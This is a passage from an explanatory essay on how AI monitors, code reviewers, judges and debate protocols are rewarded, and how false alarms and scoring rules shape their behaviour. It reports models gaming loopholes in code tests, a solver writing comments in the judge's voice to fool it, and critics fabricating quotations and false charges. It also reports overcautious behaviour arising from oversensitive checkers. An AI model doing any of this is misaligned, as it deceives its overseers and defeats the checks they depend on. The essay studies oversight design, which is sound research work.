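A developer can also penalise harmful corrections directly. In *ReCrit* (2026), a model answers a scientific question and can then change its answer during a critique stage. It gains 1 point for correcting a wrong answer and loses 1 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. It gains 0.6 for keeping a right answer and loses 0.1 if both its first and final answers are wrong. If the model could always fix a wrong answer, changing its answer would raise its expected score only when the first answer had at least a 59% chance of being wrong. If it could fix only half of its wrong answers,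 that threshold would rise to about 74%. The penalty for staying wrong is deliberately small because a large one could teach the model to change answers blindly.

Training can cause overflagging even without a reward for flags. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to reproduce the correct labels for up to 153,581 examples, then tested it on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. "Gamed code tasks" in the table are programming tasks where a model exploited a loophole instead of doing what the user wanted. None of the training data covered these.

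| Training data | Insecure code: missed | Insecure code: false alarms | Gamed code tasks: missed | Gamed code tasks: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 29% | 49% | 35% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 3% | 86% | 6% |
| Sycophantic answers to questions | 21% | 67% | 7% | 89% |
| Full training set | 0% | 2% | 70% | 7% |

After training on insecure code, the monitor recognised insecure code very well but missed most gamed tasks. Training on sycophantic answers made it flag nearly everything. Unlike the test samples, the training examples did not have to come in matched pairs, so an excess of bad examples may have biased it towards flagging.

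The monitor trained on sycophantic answers had the lowest miss rate on gamed tasks, but it flagged 93% of the bad samples and 89% of the good ones, so its flags carried almost no information. The monitor trained on everything caught only 30% of the bad samples, but it was about four times as likely to flag a bad sample as a good one. If 1% of tasks were gamed, about 4% of its flags would be correct, compared with 1% for the monitor trained on sycophantic answers and 1.5% for the original model.

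### OpenAI's code reviewer

A critic that people use every day has to be worth reading. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a code reviewer that OpenAI trained to comment on proposed changes to software. They accepted slightly lower recall in return for higher precision, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They wanted comments that maximise

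P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

This formula has the same form as the reporting rule for an overseer, but it counts only gains and losses to the people who receive the report. If catching a bug early saves an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm does another ten minutes' worth of damage, a comment is worth making when it has at least a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves ten hours, the threshold falls to about 2.5%. If pointing out a spelling mistake saves only two minutes, it is never worth five minutes of checking, even when the comment is correct. The formula therefore discourages nitpicks as well as false findings.

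Some false alarms came from missing information. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines of code, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. Giving it access to the rest of the code and letting it run programs improved both recall and precision, and training it specifically for code review helped further. Users could also use instructions to adjust how much it reported, from only the most critical problems to as many as possible.

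Programmers changed their code in 52.7% of the cases where the reviewer commented. This suggests that many comments were useful, but it does not measure precision, because a programmer may ignore a real but minor problem or make a needless change to satisfy the reviewer. The reviewer commented on only 36% of the proposals written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent.

Trębacz and colleagues set a different standard for checkers that grade a model during training. They say these checkers should catch as many mistakes as possible and can be somewhat oversensitive. No programmer has to read each false alarm. But they warn that a model trained to please such a checker may become overly cautious.

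### What false alarms cost in training

A false alarm in training can penalise a model for doing its job properly. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied this in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using Qwen3-4B and programming problems. The scoring had a loophole that let the model get the full reward without solving the problem. A monitor read each answer, and the model lost points whenever the monitor flagged an answer as cheating.

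The researchers simulated monitors to isolate the effect of their accuracy. They started with the correct label for every answer and reversed some at random, producing monitors that were right 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. They ran each experiment ten times, with the training data in a different order each time.

The average rewards show why the monitor's accuracy matters. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests, and lost 3 if the monitor flagged it. The model solved about 35% of problems when it tried honestly. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a 90% accurate monitor, cheating earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The other rows of this table use the same calculation.

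| Monitor accuracy | Cheating earns | Honest attempt earns | Honest reward lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 1.50 |

A less accurate monitor misses more cheating and penalises more honest work. In this example, the two kinds of error contribute equally to narrowing the gap in reward between honest and dishonest answers. Below about 83% accuracy, cheating earns a higher reward on average. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same loss of deterrence when courts punish innocent people.

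In the experiments, more accurate simulated monitors led to less cheating and to better performance on problems where the loophole was closed. The averages in the table are only a rough guide because the share of problems the model can solve changes during training. A model that solves 80% of problems honestly would have much less to gain from cheating, even with a 70% accurate monitor.

The simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy also did at least as well as real monitors that had scored the same or higher before training. Their errors were random, while real monitors make consistent mistakes, which can do lasting damage. If a monitor always flags an unusual but correct method, training will steadily discourage the model from using it, whereas random false alarms are spread across all good methods.

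Wong and colleagues still advise developers to let monitors flag freely during training, because weak or infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating. Their advice supports OpenAI's tolerance of oversensitive checkers in training. But none of the methods Wong's team tried fully prevented cheating without making the model worse at its task.

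## Debate when the accuser or the judge is paid for faults

DeepSeek trained a second model to check whether its verifier's complaints were real. In a debate, the model whose work is criticized does this checking, because it loses most if a false complaint succeeds. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI this way. Two models see a question and each gives an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum. After training, users need only the opening answer, not the full debate.

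In one example from Irving and colleagues, Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge can then decide by checking one fact instead of comparing every destination. Debate depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues said only experiments could establish.

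"AI Safety via Debate" first tested the method on pictures of handwritten digits. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three pixels to the judge, an image classifier that could see nothing else. The judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when it saw six random pixels. But the debaters could only choose which pixels to reveal, not fake them, whereas debaters who use words can make up evidence.

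### Three ways to pay for a verdict

Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of containing an error. An accuser can claim that it does, and a judge then rules on the claim.

If the judge earns a point for each charge upheld and nothing for each one rejected, it earns the most by upholding every charge and has no reason to read the debate. Across many answers like this one, four in five upheld charges would be false. Paying only for upheld charges that later prove true doesn't help, because upholding still earns 0.2 points on average and rejecting earns nothing.

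The judge could instead state a probability q that the answer contains an error and lose points when the truth comes out. Under the squared-error rule, also known as the Brier score, the judge loses (1 − q)² if there is an error and q² if there isn't. The average loss is

0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q² = (q − 0.2)² + 0.16,

which is smallest when q is 0.2.

| Judge's stated chance of an error | Average loss |
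|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

A proper scoring rule gives a judge the best average score for stating its true probability. Some reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. Suppose the judge reports a probability q that there is an error, and loses the plain difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 − q if there is an error and q if there isn't. A judge who believes the chance of an error is 20% loses 0.32 on average by reporting 20% but only 0.20 by reporting 0%, so it should deny that there was any chance of an error. DeepSeek's reward for its verifier used the plain difference between grades.

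The squared-error rule also rewards careful reading. A judge who settles the question beyond doubt loses no points, 0.16 fewer than a judge who makes an honest guess. But the rule requires someone to eventually find out whether the answer was wrong, at least for a random sample of cases.

In the third scheme, the accuser earns 1 point for an upheld charge, loses 1 for a rejected charge, and gets nothing for staying silent. If the judge is always right, accusing this answer, which has a 20% chance of containing an error, earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average. With such a judge, the accuser should stay silent unless the chance of an error is above 50%. This is the reporting rule with a penalty equal to the bounty.

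A fallible judge lowers that threshold. If a charge against this answer has a 20% chance of being true, and the judge upholds 90% of true charges and 40% of false ones, the charge succeeds 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 50% of the time, and the accuser breaks even. If the judge is paid for each fault it upholds, the accuser wins every time.

### How the right of reply limits false charges

The second debater can answer a charge before the judge rules. Since it loses whatever the accuser gains, it has as much reason to expose a false charge as the accuser has to press one. If replies cut the share of false charges that the judge upholds from 40% to 10%, a charge against the answer in the example succeeds 26% of the time, and the accuser loses 0.48 points on average by making it. Hospitals can also appeal Medicare auditors' findings, but only after the findings are made and at their own expense.

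A reply also narrows the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one model that writes code and another that reviews it. The reviewer says a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step to show it doesn't. The reviewer then disputes one step, which relies on a software library, and the coder cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

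Irving and colleagues add that a debater should be able to win by refuting just one of the other side's arguments. Otherwise an accuser could make ten weak charges and hope that one went unanswered.

The right of reply does not help when the judge cannot follow the reply. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over one lemma in a proof thousands of pages long, where the judge doesn't know what most of the words mean. Judges may also favour whatever they already believe. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested conversations in which an AI model argued for a true or a false claim. When people had little confidence in their own view, the false claims persuaded them as often as the true ones. These conversations had no opposing debater, so the result shows how much a judge may depend on having one.

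If only winning counts, a losing debater has little reason to hold back, because a wild accusation with a 10% chance of success is better than conceding. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges could give graded scores, so that a desperate move that weakens a debater's case on average also lowers the debater's expected score.

### When a charge costs more to refute than to make

Claiming that there is a bug somewhere in 10,000 lines of code takes one sentence, but refuting the claim could take weeks. A judge can require the accuser to name the line, but this also rules out correct accusations when the accuser cannot find the bug.

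Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a model claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest model divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Its opponent knows that the argument is wrong somewhere, but would need an impractical amount of computing to find where.

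In prover-estimator debate, the prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the opponent, called the estimator, states how likely each is to be true instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks one claim and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. It earns an amount proportional to the estimate's error if it has the direction right, and loses that amount if it has it wrong. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can check.

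Suppose exactly one of the prover's ten claims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average it gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

The same payments discourage an estimator from casting doubt on everything. If it assigns only a 60% probability to a claim that the prover can show to be true, it loses 0.4.

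Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can keep a dishonest prover from winning. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims barely affect the conclusion. (They corrected their definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in the main theorem.) For example, if two thirds of studies support a drug, just under a sixth of all the studies could be flawed without changing the majority. A ten-step proof is less stable. If the estimator gives each step a 95% chance of being right, the chance that the whole proof holds could be as low as 50%. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable even when they are correct, so it protects against dishonest provers partly by accepting some false findings against honest ones.

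The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. For an argument as stable as the drug example, in a debate three levels deep, it is 1/256 of the largest possible reward in the final round. A model could easily fail to learn from a signal that weak.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried the protocol on reading-comprehension questions, using the squared-error rule to train the estimator. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative behaviour. But Guan and Hou used a very small model, with about a billion parameters, which sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about how a stronger model would do.

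### Whether debate makes judges more accurate

In early experiments with language models, the debaters often had a text that the judge could not see. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 128 questions from each of nine. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. They were also more accurate after a debate than when answering alone if only the debaters had the text, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

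They also let one debater choose its answer and had the other oppose it. When the chosen answer was wrong, judges caught the mistake much more often than in consultancy. When it was right, they did slightly worse, so having an opponent who always objects led them to reject some correct answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training debaters to win raised judges' accuracy by four percentage points.

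*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people. The judges chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, then chose again after reading a debate. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half of the human judges began with a false belief about the wider topic.

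| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

The gains for people and for GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, but the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 was not. Even after a debate, people did only moderately better than chance. Those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time. If their ratings are read as probabilities, they were overconfident, and a squared-error rule would have penalised them for that.

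Since one debater always had to defend a falsehood, this design cannot show how often a critic would choose to accuse a correct answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) let the critic agree or disagree. It paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. In three of the five pairings, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with debate than with consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. In these pairings, the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which they rejected right answers stayed about the same.

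Debate made no difference in the other two pairings, where the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. The judges in these pairings tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it. In a review of correct verdicts, one judge worked through the problem itself in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic, but in 16 to 31% with one.

Letting the debaters reply to each other had no measurable benefit, possibly because these critics had little to gain from bluffing. They had not been trained to win, and more of their mistakes came from endorsing wrong answers than from inventing objections to right ones.

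Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many answers and critiques and favouring those that did best with the judge. On 28 questions, adding a critic generally made the favoured answers more accurate, but favouring the most persuasive critiques made no significant difference. Critics that could not reason privately often named several imaginary flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge distrusted them, so overflagging can lead a judge to dismiss real flaws too.

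### Critics trained to win

Full training gave critics a stronger reason to bluff. At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions. A weaker model, which they did not train, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used an answer key only to measure the results.

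Under this scheme a critic gets almost no reward for conceding and at least as much for making a false charge. The probability of a fault needed to justify an accusation is therefore zero instead of 50%. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles seldom won a majority of votes, but they sometimes won one or two, and each vote increased the critic's reward. The graded scores that Irving and colleagues had hoped would discourage gambling therefore gave the critic a reason to nitpick.

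The reward also overrode the instructions, which suggests that a warning in a prompt is a weak safeguard. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), the debaters' instructions mention deductions for unsupported claims and misrepresented evidence. A model in training would probably learn to ignore such a warning unless these faults actually lowered its reward.

The answers still improved. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one, compared with 77.3% when the reward came from the answer key. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by writing comments in the judge's voice, and its accuracy then declined. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak, but this depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length.

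Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy almost back to the stronger judge's level. The judge focused more on the mathematics, although the solver's replies were full of capital letters and accusations. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference.

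In a side experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for classifying them correctly, but made slow progress when rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth, so an accuser may know that a charge is sound and still struggle to prove it. Early trials that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, which suggests that giving an accuser an alternative to winning or losing may not be enough on its own.

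It is unknown how much the reward increased false accusations. Kenton and colleagues describe made-up quotations they noticed while reading transcripts but do not count them, and their main measure of the judge's accuracy combines wrongly accepted answers with wrongly rejected ones. Elasky and colleagues counted mistaken objections, but only from critics that had not been trained to win. None of these experiments compared copies of the same critic trained with and without a penalty for rejected charges, or tested a judge rewarded for each fault it upholds.
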